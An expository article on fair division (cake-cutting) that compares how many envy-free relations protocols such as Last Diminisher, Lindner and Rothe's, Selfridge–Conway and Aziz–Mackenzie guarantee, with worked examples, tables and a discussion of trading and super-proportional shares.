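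For the same reason, disagreement over the pieces raises the guarantee. When the choosers between them accept too few pieces for each to get one, some players, always including Ada, leave with pieces that none of the remaining players accepted. The remaining players put the rest of the cake back together and start again with a new divider. If only Ada leaves in the first round, Lindner and Rothe's count for four players is at least 8 relations instead of 6. Ben, Cleo and Dan have all refused Ada's piece, so none of them will envy her.

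In the Cut Your Own Piece protocol, every player marks off n pieces, each worth 1/n to her. The protocol also reaches 2n−2 under what Lindner and Rothe call the left-right strategy. The leftmost piece goes to the player whose first mark is furthest left. The rightmost piece goes to the player whose last mark is furthest right, or to the player whose last mark is second furthest right if the same player would get both pieces. The other players divide the middle using their existing marks.

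Nobody has to value another player's piece here, but limits on some of these values can be inferred. All the leftmost pieces start at 0. If Ada's ends at 0.2 and Ben's at 0.3, then Ben values Ada's piece at 1/n or less, because it lies inside a piece that he values at 1/n. So n−1 players don't envy the one who gets the leftmost piece, and by the same reasoning the n−2 in the middle don't envy the one who gets the rightmost. The player on the left has 1/n and so can't envy everybody, which gives one last case of a player not envying another.

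The inference depends on a shared starting point. Ben's second piece starts at his own first mark and Cleo's starts at hers, so comparing where they end doesn't show what either piece is worth to the other player. Lindner and Rothe conclude that no way of handing out the pieces can raise the DGEF above 2n−2, since the two ends of the cake are the only boundaries the players have in common. Last Diminisher achieves a higher DGEF because, after a player leaves, the remaining players can all measure from the new edge of the cake, which makes their answers comparable again.

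### Lindner and Rothe's protocol for four players

Lindner and Rothe designed a protocol of their own to raise the DGEF. Their version for four players has three stages:

1. Each player marks the point to the right of which the cake is worth exactly 1/4 to her.
2. The player whose mark is furthest right takes the piece from there to the end of the cake, and leaves.
3. The other three divide the rest by the Selfridge–Conway protocol, which leaves no envy among three players.

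The first two stages amount to a round of Last Diminisher with marks instead of trimming. Suppose Dan leaves. The other three value his piece at 1/4 or less, so the rest of the cake is worth at least 3/4 to each of them. Selfridge–Conway gives each at least a third of that, so everyone has at least 1/4.

The degree of guaranteed envy-freeness (DGEF) is 10 out of 12. Six envy-free relations hold among Ada, Ben and Cleo, because the Selfridge–Conway protocol is envy-free. Three more hold because none of them envies Dan, whose piece is worth at most 1/4 to them. The last holds because Dan values his own piece at 1/4, so the other three can't each be worth more than that to him. He may still envy two of the others. In Lindner and Rothe's example, he values his own share at 1/4, Ada's at 1/8, and Ben's and Cleo's at 5/16 each.

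If Dan stayed to inspect the later shares, he could report his envy, but trimming the piece he envied would no longer work. In Last Diminisher, trimming is harmless because the trimmed piece still meets the trimmer's target, so she is willing to take it. Dan already has his share. If he trims Ben's, Ben may be left with less than he was promised, and somebody still has to get the trimmings. Aziz attributes the difficulty of envy-free division to this unallocated cake, called the residue, which careful steps tend to leave behind and which the protocol must eventually hand out too.

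Early detection also relies on honest answers. Suppose Dan's true mark would be furthest right, but he marks a point further left in the hope of a larger piece. If his mark is still the furthest right, he gets the larger piece, though the others still value it at 1/4 or less. If it isn't, somebody else leaves with a piece worth at least 1/4 to Dan. He is then guaranteed only a third of a remainder that may be worth less than 3/4 to him, so he can end up with less than 1/4. Lindner and Rothe call the protocol strategy-proof in the limited sense that a cheat gives up her own guarantee of a proportional share but can't take away anyone else's. The same applies to envy, because Ada's assurance that she won't envy the player who leaves depends on where she put her own mark.

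### More than four players

For larger numbers of players, Lindner and Rothe give pieces to two players in each round. When s players remain, each marks a piece at the left end of the remaining cake that they value at 1/s of it, and another at the right end. The player who marked the smallest left-hand piece takes it, the player who marked the smallest right-hand piece takes it, and both leave. Nobody envies either of them, and they don't envy each other, because all s players value both pieces at 1/s or less.

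One player, say Ada, may have marked the smallest piece at both ends. Giving the right-hand piece to the next player in line, as the left-right strategy does, might then make Ada envious. Instead, the protocol sets aside the strip to the right of her right-hand mark, and everybody marks off another 1/s leftward from there. This repeats until another player marks the smallest piece or ties for it, which takes at most s−2 repetitions. If Ada's piece were always the smallest, s of her pieces would cover the whole remaining cake, yet another player would value them together at less than the whole, which is impossible. The strips set aside go back into the cake for the next round.

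If n is even, the process eventually reaches four players, who use the four-player protocol. If n is odd, it reaches three, who use Selfridge–Conway directly.

A round with s players secures 2(s−1) envy-free relations, since two players leave and the other s−1 players don't envy the one leaving in each case. With eight players, the first round gives 14 and the second gives 10. Lindner and Rothe then add 3 because three players don't envy the fourth-to-last player to leave, and 6 for the last three players among themselves, which makes 33. Their general formula for n players is 1 + ⌈n²/2⌉.

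At n = 4 the formula gives 9, but the direct count gives 10 because it includes one more relation for Dan. No player can envy everybody, so each has at least one other player she doesn't envy. When players leave in pairs, the count already includes this relation, since neither envies her partner. Dan leaves alone, so his relation has to be added, and Lindner and Rothe treat four players as an exception.

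The exception looks unnecessary. Whenever n is even, one player leaves alone when four remain, taking exactly a quarter of the remaining cake by her own measure. The other three share the rest, so by her measure they can't all have more than she does. This adds one relation for every even n from 4 upward, which makes the total n²/2 + 2, or 34 for eight players.

The table below lists the guarantees. The rows marked "hand count" use the arguments given here, and the others use Lindner and Rothe's published figures.

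| Protocol | Envy-free relations guaranteed | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any proportional protocol | n | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Lone Divider | 2n−2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Cut Your Own Piece, left-right strategy | 2n−2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Divide-and-conquer | n⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2n − 2^(⌊log₂ n⌋+1) | 5 | 8 | 24 |
| Last Diminisher | 2 + n(n−1)/2 | 5 | 8 | 30 |
| Last Diminisher, equal share of what remains (hand count) | n(n+1)/2 − 1 | 5 | 9 | 35 |
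| Lindner and Rothe's protocol | 1 + ⌈n²/2⌉, but 10 at n = 4 | 6 | 10 | 33 |
| One leaver at a time, then Selfridge–Conway (hand count) | n(n+1)/2 | 6 | 10 | 36 |
| Complete envy-freeness | n(n−1) | 6 | 12 | 56 |

Lindner and Rothe's protocol does better than the published figure for Last Diminisher because it resets the target to 1/s in every round, where s is the number of players left, and because the last three players finish without envy. Lindner and Rothe attribute the improvement to serving two players at once, but that seems to lower the number of envy-free relations guaranteed. If one player at a time leaves with an equal share of what remains, the s−1 others don't envy the leaver, and the leaver doesn't envy at least one of them, which makes s relations. The next round adds s−1, so two rounds guarantee 2s−1, whereas a single round in which two players leave guarantees only 2s−2.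 Repeating the four-player protocol's opening round until three players remain keeps both advantages and guarantees 36 relations for eight players, against 34 for the paired version.

In 2009, Lindner and Rothe's protocol had the highest DGEF of any known bounded protocol for an arbitrary number of players. The later envy-free protocols guarantee all 56 envy-free relations among eight players, but they are much more complicated than a single pass in which players mark the cake and leave.

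### Limiting the envy of the most envious player

Brams and colleagues devised a variant of Even and Paz's protocol to limit how many people any one player can envy. All the players mark the halfway point (or the nearest possible ratio, if their number is odd), and the protocol cuts the cake strictly between the two middle marks instead of on one of them.

When a protocol repeatedly splits the players into two groups of nearly equal size and divides the cake between them, no player can envy more than n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 1 others. Each player takes part in at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ rounds, and each round leaves at least one person in the other group whom she doesn't envy. Splitting in a different ratio can't lower this limit. With four players she can envy at most one other, and with eight at most four. In Last Diminisher, the first player to leave can envy two others when there are four players and six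 when there are eight.

This reasoning applies wherever the cut falls between the middle marks, so it covers Even and Paz's original protocol too. Lindner and Rothe find the same DGEF for both versions. Moving the cut off the marks mainly affects how much cake the players get, since both sides can then have more than the minimum. Brams and colleagues also let players trade at the end and count only the envy that trading can't remove, whereas the DGEF describes a division before any trades.

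Two protocols can guarantee the same number of envy-free relations but differ in how many others a single player may envy. Divide-and-conquer and Last Diminisher (with the target fixed at 1/4 of the whole cake) both have a degree of guaranteed envy-freeness (DGEF) of 8 for four players. In the worst case for divide-and-conquer, each player envies one other. In the worst case for Last Diminisher, two players envy two others each and the remaining two envy nobody, so divide-and-conquer does better at limiting individual envy.

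The individual limit does not reflect improvements for anyone but the most envious player. Replacing Last Diminisher with Lindner and Rothe's four-player protocol raises the DGEF from 8 to 10, because the second player to leave no longer envies anyone. The first player to leave can still envy two others, so the limit stays at 2. By that standard, divide-and-conquer is better than Lindner and Rothe's protocol, even though divide-and-conquer can leave four players envious and Lindner and Rothe's can leave only one.

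## Gains that only comparison reveals: trades and shares above one nth

Brams and colleagues let the players trade once everyone has a share. Trading removes some envy but cannot remove all of it. Feldman and Kirman had repairs of this kind in mind when they counted envious pairs in 1974. A protocol could aim only for proportional shares and leave the players to reduce envy by trading, but to trade they would need the same valuations that they would have needed earlier.

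### Exchanges along a cycle

An envy graph has a point for each player and an arrow from Ada to Ben if Ada envies Ben. If arrows run both ways between Ada and Ben, each prefers the other's share, so both gain by swapping. Longer cycles of arrows allow exchanges that no two players would make on their own.

Tasnádi's procedure can produce such a cycle. When Ben and Cleo mark different pairs of pieces, the finished shares can have these values:

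| | Ada's share | Ben's share | Cleo's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ben | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Cleo | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Ada would like Ben's share, but Ben values hers at only 1/6 and won't swap. The other two pairs won't swap either, for the same reason. But if Ada takes Ben's share, Ben takes Cleo's and Cleo takes Ada's, each gets a share they value at 1/2 instead of 1/3. Nobody then envies anyone else, so the number of envy-free relations rises from three to six.

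Exchanges like this can't increase envy, because the shares stay the same and only their owners change. Everyone on the cycle moves to a share she values more, so she envies fewer shares. Everyone else envies the same shares as before, though some of those now have new owners. *Parameterized Guarantees for Almost Envy-Free Allocations* (2023) describes this as arrows shifting or disappearing, with no new ones forming. The total amount of envy also falls with every exchange, according to *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025). In the example, it falls from 1/2 to 0.

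The exchanges also eventually end. With n shares, each player can move to a share they prefer at most n−1 times, so *Simultaneous EF1 and approximate MMS allocations for submodular valuations* (2026) gives a limit of n(n−1) exchanges, or 90 for ten players. The limit is lower if the division is proportional, because it then starts with at most n(n−2) cases of envy and each exchange removes at least two. Ten players would then need at most 40 exchanges.

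In 2004 Richard Lipton and three co-authors built these exchanges into a procedure for goods that cannot be cut, such as furniture. As *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser, 2026) describes, the procedure hands out items one at a time, always to a player nobody envies. If every player is envied, moving from a player to someone who envies her, and so on, must eventually lead back to a player already visited, which reveals a cycle. Each player on the cycle then takes the bundle of the player she envies, and this repeats until there is a player nobody envies. Since nobody envied the recipient before she got the new item, nobody would envy her without it. The final allocation is therefore "envy-free up to one item", which is weaker than envy-freeness but always achievable with indivisible goods.

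### The same questions, asked later

The three-way exchange requires Ada to say that she prefers Ben's share, Ben that he prefers Cleo's, and Cleo that she prefers Ada's. These preferences can't be inferred from the value each player places on their own share, which is 1/3 in every case. Finding every cycle may require the whole envy graph, which takes 56 value queries for eight players with single-interval shares. The queries don't have to be repeated after an exchange, because the shares themselves haven't changed.

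Brams and colleagues make trading the sixth and last rule of their protocol. A protocol with that rule requires players to value one another's shares, so trading is not an exception to Lindner and Rothe's lemma, which is about protocols that don't require this.

The answers can achieve less after a piece has been handed out. Until then, the protocol can still trim it. Afterwards, trading can only change who holds which share, which does not help when the envy forms no cycle. In the Last Diminisher example, Ada valued her own share at 1/3 and Cleo's at 4/9. Cleo valued her own share at 7/18 and Ada's at 2/9, so she had no reason to swap. Nobody else in that division envied anyone, so there was no cycle.

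Ada and Cleo also cannot both gain by exchanging parts of their shares. Cleo values every stretch of cake at its length, so she gains only if she receives a longer stretch than she gives up. Ada's share is all chocolate, which she values at 3/2 per unit of length, and she values nothing in Cleo's share at a higher rate. Any exchange that benefits Cleo therefore leaves Ada worse off.

The worst case for Lone Chooser contains both mutual and one-way envy. Ada and Ben envy each other, and Cleo envies Ada. If Ada and Ben swap shares, each gets a share they value at 1/2 of the cake, but Cleo now envies Ben, who holds Ada's old share. The swap raises the number of envy-free relations from three to five out of six, and no further trade can make the sixth envy-free.

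Trading also depends on what the players choose to report. Amanatidis and colleagues note that the procedure can build its envy graph only from reported valuations, so a player can hide envy or invent it. They look for equilibria, in which no player could gain by changing only her own report. With four or more players, every variant they study has an equilibrium in which one player, by her true values, doesn't get even a fixed fraction of the up-to-one-item guarantee. Their results concern indivisible items handed out over many rounds, so they don't directly apply to a single round of trading at the end of a cake division.

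### How many relations trading can secure

Once the players have exchanged shares along every cycle, no two of them envy each other. Each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs therefore contains at least one envy-free relation, and Lindner and Rothe take n(n−1)/2 as the minimum for any protocol followed by trading. With eight players, trading raises Lone Chooser's DGEF from 8 to at least 28.

If the division is proportional, the minimum is one higher. Without cycles, the players can stand in a line so that every arrow points towards the back. If every pair contained an arrow, the player at the front would envy everybody else, which proportionality rules out. So Lone Chooser with trading guarantees at least 29 relations among eight players.

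Divide-and-conquer does better. Lindner and Rothe calculate that trading raises its number of guaranteed envy-free relations to n(n+1)/2 − 1, which for eight players is an increase from 24 to 35. They rely on a result by Brams and colleagues that at most (n−1)(n−2)/2 cases of envy can exist under divide-and-conquer if no trade is possible.

The protocol makes n−1 cuts, and exactly one of them separates each pair of players. For each cut, every player affected has at least one person on the other side whom she doesn't envy. Suppose that in every pair separated by some cut, at least one player envied the other. The person Ada doesn't envy would then have to envy Ada, and likewise every other player would be envied by someone on the other side. Tracing this envy backwards from player to player would lead to a cycle. If there are no cycles, then, each cut separates at least one pair with no envy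 in either direction. Eight players form 28 pairs, and seven cuts leave at most 21 with envy, so at least 35 of the 56 relations are envy-free. Brams and colleagues give an example that reaches 21, in which four players each envy four others.

Lindner and Rothe point out that a protocol whose DGEF is already n(n−1)/2 or more may gain nothing from trading. In Last Diminisher, which is such a protocol, players envy only people who leave after them, so the arrows never form a cycle. If each departing player takes an equal share of what remains, Last Diminisher guarantees 35 relations among eight players without trading, as many as divide-and-conquer guarantees with trading.

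They also suggest redividing the shares of the three most envied players by the Selfridge–Conway protocol, to gain three more relations. Unlike trading, this cuts the shares again, and it could leave a player who liked her own share best worse off, because she is now sure of only a third of the three shares combined.

Lindner and Rothe leave trades out of the DGEF because they want it to describe the protocol itself, not what the players do afterwards. Where the protocol ends is partly a matter of definition, since Brams and colleagues write trading into their rules. But excluding trades keeps the measure informative. With trades included, the minimum for Lone Chooser among eight players would be 29, almost the same as the published 30 for Last Diminisher, even though Lone Chooser alone guarantees only 8.

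### Cutting between two marks

The three-way exchange removed envy and also raised the value each player placed on her own share from 1/3 to 1/2. A division is super-proportional, or strongly fair, if every player values her share at more than 1/n. This is impossible if all the players have identical measures. Rothe notes that the measures need to differ only on some piece of cake, however small, but that a protocol may have to specify how they differ.

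A super-proportional division gives players a reason to divide the good at all. As Jankó, Joó and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Connected Strongly-Proportional Cake-Cutting*, if everyone gets exactly 1/n, they could almost as well sell the land and split the money.

Suppose Ada and Ben each mark the point that splits the cake in half by their own valuation, Ada at 0.4 and Ben at 0.6. In cut-and-choose with Ada as the cutter, she cuts at 0.4, Ben takes the right-hand piece, and Ada gets exactly half by her own valuation. A protocol that uses both marks can cut at 0.5 instead. Ada gets the left piece and Ben the right, and each piece extends 0.1 past its owner's mark. If each player's value is spread evenly within each side of their mark, each piece is worth 7/12 to its owner.

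The marks are useful because both players answered the same question about the same cake. Together, the marks show that the stretch from 0 to 0.4 is worth 1/2 to Ada and less than 1/2 to Ben. Either mark alone would be compatible with the players having identical measures. If their measures were identical, any single cut that gave one player more than half would give the other less than half.

If Ada's half-mark falls in a stretch of cake that is worthless to her, say from 0.4 to 0.5, then every point in that stretch is a half-mark for her. A cut at 0.5 gives her only half, but a cut at 0.55 would still work. Jankó and colleagues prove that two players can both get more than half in single intervals exactly when their sets of half-marks don't overlap.

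Lindner and Rothe modify their four-player protocol similarly. Suppose the players mark off their quarters at the right-hand end, with Dan's mark furthest right, at 0.8, and Cleo's next, at 0.7. Dan takes everything from 0.75, halfway between the two marks, instead of from 0.8, and so gets more than 1/4. The other three still value his piece at less than 1/4, since it lies strictly inside the pieces they marked, so each values the remainder, which they divide by Selfridge–Conway, at more than 3/4.

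All four now have more than 1/4, and the players haven't had to answer any extra questions. This works only if one player alone has the rightmost mark, because a tie there leaves no gap to cut in. For five or more players, Lindner and Rothe make the same change at both ends of the cake in the first round. Each end must then have an outermost mark without a tie, and the two marks must belong to different players.

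### Woodall's theorem and its successors

Some disagreements don't show up in the players' half-marks. Suppose the four quarters of a cake are worth 3/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4 to Ada, and 1/8, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/4 to Ben. Both have their half-mark at the middle, so no single cut gives both of them more than half. But if Ada takes the first and third quarters and Ben the second and fourth, each has 5/8.

Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier proved in 1961 that a super-proportional division exists whenever at least two players have different measures, however many players there are. Their proof didn't show how to find one. Douglas Woodall published the first constructive proof in *A note on the cake-division problem* (1986). His method starts from a known piece that two players value differently. In the example this can be the first quarter, which is worth 3/8 to Ada and 1/8 to Ben. The method also uses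 a fraction between the two values, here 1/4:

1. Ada cuts the other three quarters, worth 5/8 to her, into three parts that she values equally, at 5/24 each.
2. Ben picks the part he likes best. The three are together worth 7/8 to him, so his favourite is worth at least 7/24.
3. Ada and Ben divide the other two parts by cut-and-choose.
4. Ada adds the first quarter to her share, and Ben adds his favourite part to his.

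Ada gets 3/8 plus at least 5/24, which makes at least 7/12. Ben gets his favourite part plus at least half of what the other two are worth to him, and this also comes to at least 7/12. (If the fraction is p/q, Ada cuts the disputed piece into p equal parts and the rest into q−p. With 1/4, the disputed piece stays whole.)

Further players join as in Lone Chooser, but with finer slices. When Cleo arrives, Ada and Ben each cut their share into five equal slices instead of three, and Cleo takes her favourite two from each. Ada and Ben each had at least 7/12 of the cake and keep three fifths of that, which is at least 7/20. Cleo gets at least 2/5, so all three have more than 1/3. This works even if Cleo's measure is identical to Ada's, because one disagreement between two players is enough to benefit everybody.

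The smaller the first surplus, the more slices the method takes. If Ada and Ben had only 0.501 each, they would have to cut 251 slices and let Cleo take 84. The number of slices therefore has no upper limit that depends only on the number of players. Finding a disputed piece may also take any number of questions, because two players whose answers have all matched so far may still have measures that differ between the points the questions covered.

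Jankó and Joó (2021), in *Cutting a cake for infinitely many guests*, use the disputed piece in a simpler way. They divide it and the rest of the cake separately, and adjust how much of each part the two players are entitled to. In the example, Ada could claim 2/3 of the first quarter and 2/5 of the rest, and Ben 1/5 of the first quarter and 19/35 of the rest. Each player values their own claims at 1/2. Together the claims use only 13/15 of the first quarter and 33/35 of the rest, so both players can increase theirs. Any procedure for proportional division with unequal entitlements can then divide the two parts. The method also works when the players have unequal entitlements to the whole cake, as did Julius Barbanel's 1996 extension of Woodall's algorithm. It works even for infinitely many players.

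All these methods may leave people with scattered pieces. Jankó and colleagues ask when everyone can get more than 1/n in a single interval. If every stretch of cake has some value to every player, such a super-proportional division exists exactly when two players disagree about at least one of the points where the cake to the left is worth 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n−1)/n of the whole.

The tie that stopped Lindner and Rothe's modification shows why a disagreement is enough. Suppose Ada and Dan both mark 0.8, and Ben and Cleo both mark 0.6. Dan takes the cake from 0.8 onwards, and the other three divide the rest by Last Diminisher, with a third of it as the target. Ben and Cleo value the rest at more than 3/4, so each gets more than 1/4. Anyone with more than 1/4 can then give a thin strip to a neighbour who has exactly 1/4, and that neighbour can do the same for the next, until all four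 have more than 1/4.

If all the players agree on every one of these points, a protocol that gives each player a single interval can't give everyone more than 1/n. The points split the cake into n stretches that everyone values at 1/n. Wherever the protocol makes its n−1 cuts, at least one of the intervals lies entirely within one of those stretches, and whoever gets it has at most 1/n.

Checking for a disagreement takes at most n(n−1) queries, and Jankó and colleagues prove that no method can always do it in fewer than n(n−1)/2. For ten players these limits are 90 and 45. One query reveals at most two of the n(n−1) points, and a protocol that has missed a point can't rule out a small disagreement there. If players may find parts of the cake worthless, knowing the points is no longer enough to tell whether they disagree, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of players.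 Jankó and colleagues' method for that case uses up to n × 2^(n−1) queries, which is 5,120 for ten players.

| Method | Disagreement it needs | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Lindner and Rothe, four players | One player alone has the mark furthest right | Three of the players may get several pieces |
| Woodall | A known piece that two players value differently | May consist of many pieces |
| Jankó and Joó | A known piece that two players value differently | May consist of many pieces |
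| Jankó and colleagues, no worthless stretches | Two players reach the same multiple of 1/n at different points | Single intervals |

### What own-share answers miss

A protocol can find a surplus even if no two players value the same piece. In the division where Cleo had the chocolate, Ada the cherry and Ben the plain third, they valued their own shares at 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. These add up to 7/6, which would be impossible if the three measures were identical. Because Ben has more than 1/3, he can give Ada the strip from 2/3 to 0.7, which leaves him with 0.45 and brings her to 0.35. Ada can then give Cleo a strip of cherry 0.01 long, which leaves Ada with 0.34 and Cleo with about 0.343. Everyone now has more than 1/3, and nobody has valued anyone else's share. The protocol only has to assume that each strip is worth something to the person who receives it.

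This no longer works when every player reports exactly 1/n. The reports then add up to 1, as they would if all the measures were the same. In the earlier example of ten players in a circle, each values her own share at 1/10 and the next player's at 9/10. If each took the next player's share, the value of everyone's share would rise from 1/10 to 9/10 and all envy would disappear. But a protocol that uses only the players' values for their own shares can't distinguish these ten from ten people with identical tastes, for whom no division gives everyone more than 1/10.

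## How protocols remove all envy

In Last Diminisher and in Lindner and Rothe's four-player protocol, a player who leaves early may envy shares the others assemble after she leaves. To remove all envy, a protocol must either keep everyone involved until the end or ensure, before a player leaves, that nothing the others do later can make her envious. The Selfridge–Conway protocol combines both approaches for three players, and the protocols for more players reuse its parts.

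### Selfridge–Conway

Give Ada, Ben and Cleo new measures. Ada cuts the cake into three pieces, X, Y and Z, each worth 1/3 to her. Ben values them at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Cleo at 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. If Cleo now chose first, she would take X, and Ben would envy her, because X is worth 0.5 to him and the best piece left only 0.3. The protocol avoids this by having Ben trim X before anyone chooses. Florida International University's *Selfridge-Conway Procedure for Three Players* sets out the first stage like this:

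1. Ada cuts three pieces of equal value to her. She is valuing pieces that any of the three may receive.
2. Ben trims his favourite piece until it ties with his second favourite. He cuts X down to 0.3, the value he gives Y, and puts the trimmings aside. He is valuing pieces that Cleo may take.
3. Cleo takes whichever piece she likes best. The trimmed X is worth 0.30 to her, Y 0.25 and Z 0.35, so she takes Z. She is valuing the two pieces that will go to Ben and Ada.
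4. Ben chooses next, but must take the trimmed piece if Cleo has left it. He takes the trimmed X, worth 0.3 to him.
5. Ada gets the remaining piece, Y.

The trimmings are still unallocated. They are worth 0.2 to Ben, 0.10 to Cleo and, let us say, 0.12 to Ada. Either Ben or Cleo holds the trimmed piece, and the other one now cuts the trimmings into three parts of equal value to herself or himself. Here Cleo cuts. According to Harvey Mudd College's *Envy-free Cake Division*, the holder of the trimmed piece chooses a part first, then Ada, then whoever cut the trimmings. Suppose the parts have these values:

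| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Cleo | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Ben takes part 1, Ada takes part 2 and Cleo gets part 3. The finished shares have these values, rounded to three places:

| | Ada's share (Y and part 2) | Ben's share (trimmed X and part 1) | Cleo's share (Z and part 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.373 | 0.273 | 0.353 |
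| Ben | 0.340 | 0.400 | 0.260 |
| Cleo | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.383 |

All six relations are envy-free, since every player values her or his own share most.

### Choosing is a comparison

When Cleo takes Z, she passes over the trimmed X and Y, so neither can be worth more to her than Z. This means she envies neither of the other two players in the first stage, and she doesn't have to report a number. In general, a player can't envy someone for later taking a piece she passed over.

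Ben chooses before Ada, so he has no reason to envy her. Cleo chooses before him, but his trim leaves two pieces tied for best in his view, and she can take only one of them. Ada doesn't choose in the first stage. Her own cut protects her from envy, because no piece is worth more than 1/3 to her and she always receives an untrimmed one.

Unlike in Lone Chooser, the pieces Cleo passes over here are exactly what the other two receive in the first stage.

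The same reasoning applies to most of the second stage. Ben chooses first, so he envies nobody's part. Cleo made the parts equal in her own view, so she doesn't mind which one she gets. Ada chooses before Cleo, so she doesn't envy Cleo's part. Because values are additive, a player who envies nobody's main piece and nobody's part of the trimmings envies nobody's total share.

Ada doesn't envy Ben's share, although he took part 1, which she would have preferred, before her turn. Even if he had added all the trimmings to his trimmed X, he would only have had the original X, which she valued at 1/3, the same as her own piece, Y.

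### Domination

A player's advantage over another is how much more she values her own share than the other's. Before the trimmings are divided, Ada values Y at 0.333 and the trimmed X at 0.213, so her advantage over Ben is 0.12. She dominates him if this is at least the value she puts on the residue, the cake still unallocated. In symbols, i dominates j when vᵢ(Xᵢ) − vᵢ(Xⱼ) ≥ vᵢ(R), where Xᵢ and Xⱼ are their shares so far and R is the residue. The residue is worth exactly 0.12 to Ada, so she dominates Ben. *An Envy-Free Cake Division Protocol* (Brams and Taylor, 1995) called this an irrevocable advantage.

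A protocol can't calculate a player's advantage over another player from the value she places on her own share alone. In an example from University of Maryland course notes, Alice values her own share at 2/5, Bob's at 2/5, Carol's at 1/10 and the trimmings at 1/10. Alice dominates Carol but not Bob. Her values for her own share and the trimmings show only that Bob's and Carol's shares are together worth 1/2 to her. If each were worth 1/4, she would dominate both players, but if Carol's were worth 2/5, she would dominate only Bob. The protocol can't safely hand out the trimmings without determining whom she dominates.

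A protocol can provide this information without a direct question. In Selfridge–Conway, nobody asks Ada what the trimmed X is worth. But the trimmed X and the trimmings together make up one of her equal thirds, so her advantage over the holder of the trimmed X equals her value of the trimmings, whatever that is.

Domination lets some players leave the division early. Suppose every player outside some group dominates everyone inside it. The group can then divide the residue among its members, because even if one member took all of it, nobody outside would envy her. The members only gain from the extra cake, so they won't start to envy anyone outside. If they divide the residue without envy, the whole division is envy-free.

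*An Improved Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (Amanatidis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2018) uses domination to reduce the problem from four players to two. The protocol allocates most of the cake without envy until two players, say Ada and Dan, each dominate the other two, Ben and Cleo. Ben and Cleo then split the residue by cut-and-choose. If three players all dominate the fourth, the fourth can take the whole residue.

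A dominating player, unlike someone who leaves Last Diminisher early, has already compared her share with all of what the remaining players hold and what they have yet to divide.

Once a player dominates another, she still does after the protocol divides more of the residue without envy. Her advantage can't shrink, because she values her new piece at least as much as the other player's, and the residue can't grow. Protocols for larger numbers of players therefore establish dominations one at a time.

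### From disagreement to a bounded protocol

Brams and Taylor's protocol uses disagreements between players to establish dominations. Ada cuts some cake into pieces she values equally. If everybody agrees, each takes one and the division is finished. Otherwise somebody, say Ben, values two of the pieces differently. The protocol uses that disagreement to divide all but a small leftover without envy, so that Ada and Ben each dominate the other with respect to the leftover.

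The protocol then repeats the procedure on the leftover. With four players, one of them cuts it into twelve pieces that he values equally, and the others say whether they agree that the pieces are equal. Once everyone who disagrees dominates everyone who agrees, those who agree share the pieces equally, which is possible because twelve divides evenly among one, two, three or four people. If someone who disagrees does not yet dominate someone who agrees, the protocol uses their disagreement about the pieces to create that domination.

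Brams and Taylor's procedure is unbounded because, to turn a disagreement into domination, it must keep handing out cake until the leftover is worth less than the disagreement. This takes much longer if Ben thinks one piece is larger by a billionth of the cake than if he thinks it is larger by a tenth, and the difference can be arbitrarily small.

*A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number of Agents* (Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016) avoids this by measuring an advantage against the residue instead of the whole cake. Its basic routine, Core, generalises the first stage of Selfridge–Conway. One player, the cutter, divides the residue into n pieces that she values equally. After some trimming, each player receives all or part of a different piece, and no player envies another.

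Core hands out at least two pieces untrimmed, so the trimmings come from at most n−2 pieces. By the cutter's measure, at least one of those pieces lost at least 1/(n−2) of the new residue, and that loss is her advantage over the player who holds the piece. If she cuts again, Core hands out at least 2/n of that residue by her measure, and she keeps her advantage. With four players, her first advantage is at least half the residue, and one more call to Core at least halves the residue, so she then dominates that player. With five players she needs at most three more calls, and with ten players at most ten, whatever the players' tastes.

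Repeating Core can stop making progress, because the same person may get the most heavily trimmed piece every time. The cutter then increases her advantage over someone she already dominates and gains nothing over the others. Aziz and Mackenzie avoid this by moving pieces between players after Core allocates them.

Suppose that in one call to Core, Ben received a piece he values at 0.10, and he values Cleo's at 0.09. He marks off a strip of the residue worth 0.01 to him, his advantage over Cleo. Cleo's piece with that strip attached is as good to him as his own, so he would accept it in exchange. With enough strips attached, several players can pass their pieces around a cycle. Everybody on the cycle gained in the trades described earlier, but here a player may gain nothing. The purpose is to change who holds the piece that somebody else values much less than her own.

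Attaching Ben's strip could make a third player envious. The protocol therefore works with many similar Core allocations at once and leaves some unchanged, so that each player keeps enough of her advantage in those to offset any envy that attaching strips might cause.

Ada doesn't mark off a strip if her advantage over Cleo's piece is already large compared with the residue. For some piece, the strips eventually run out before every player is willing to hold it. The players who marked no strip on that piece then have a large advantage over its original owner and over everyone who did mark one. More calls to Core turn these advantages into dominations, and the original owner and the players who marked strips divide the residue.

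The method requires the players to agree roughly on the value of a strip, and it handles serious disagreement separately. Suppose two of five players value a strip at five times the residue or more, and the other three value it at less than a fifth of the residue. The two divide the strip among themselves without envy, and the three do the same with the residue. Each of the two gets at least half the strip, which they value more than the whole residue. Each of the three gets at least a third of the residue, which they value more than the whole strip, so neither group envies the other.

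All of this depends on players valuing what others hold. Christian Bechler and Kenan Bitikofer found a five-player case in which the trimming routine in an early version of the protocol failed because two such valuations tied. The revised protocol has a rule for deciding which of two coinciding trims counts as the larger.

### One round of the 2026 protocol

Aziz's protocol of November 2026 is also built around a cutter, trims and dominations, but it needs far fewer queries. Whenever it makes a cut that it will keep, every player still taking part reports what the new piece is worth to them. By the end of a step, these players have valued every share, so the protocol can find advantages and dominations without further queries.

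It repeats a round of cutting, testing, reassignment and repair. In Aziz's example, Ada values the three thirds of the cake at 1, 1 and 1, Ben at 1, 2 and 4, and Cleo at 1, 2 and 5. (The totals differ because Aziz doesn't scale the whole cake's value to 1.)

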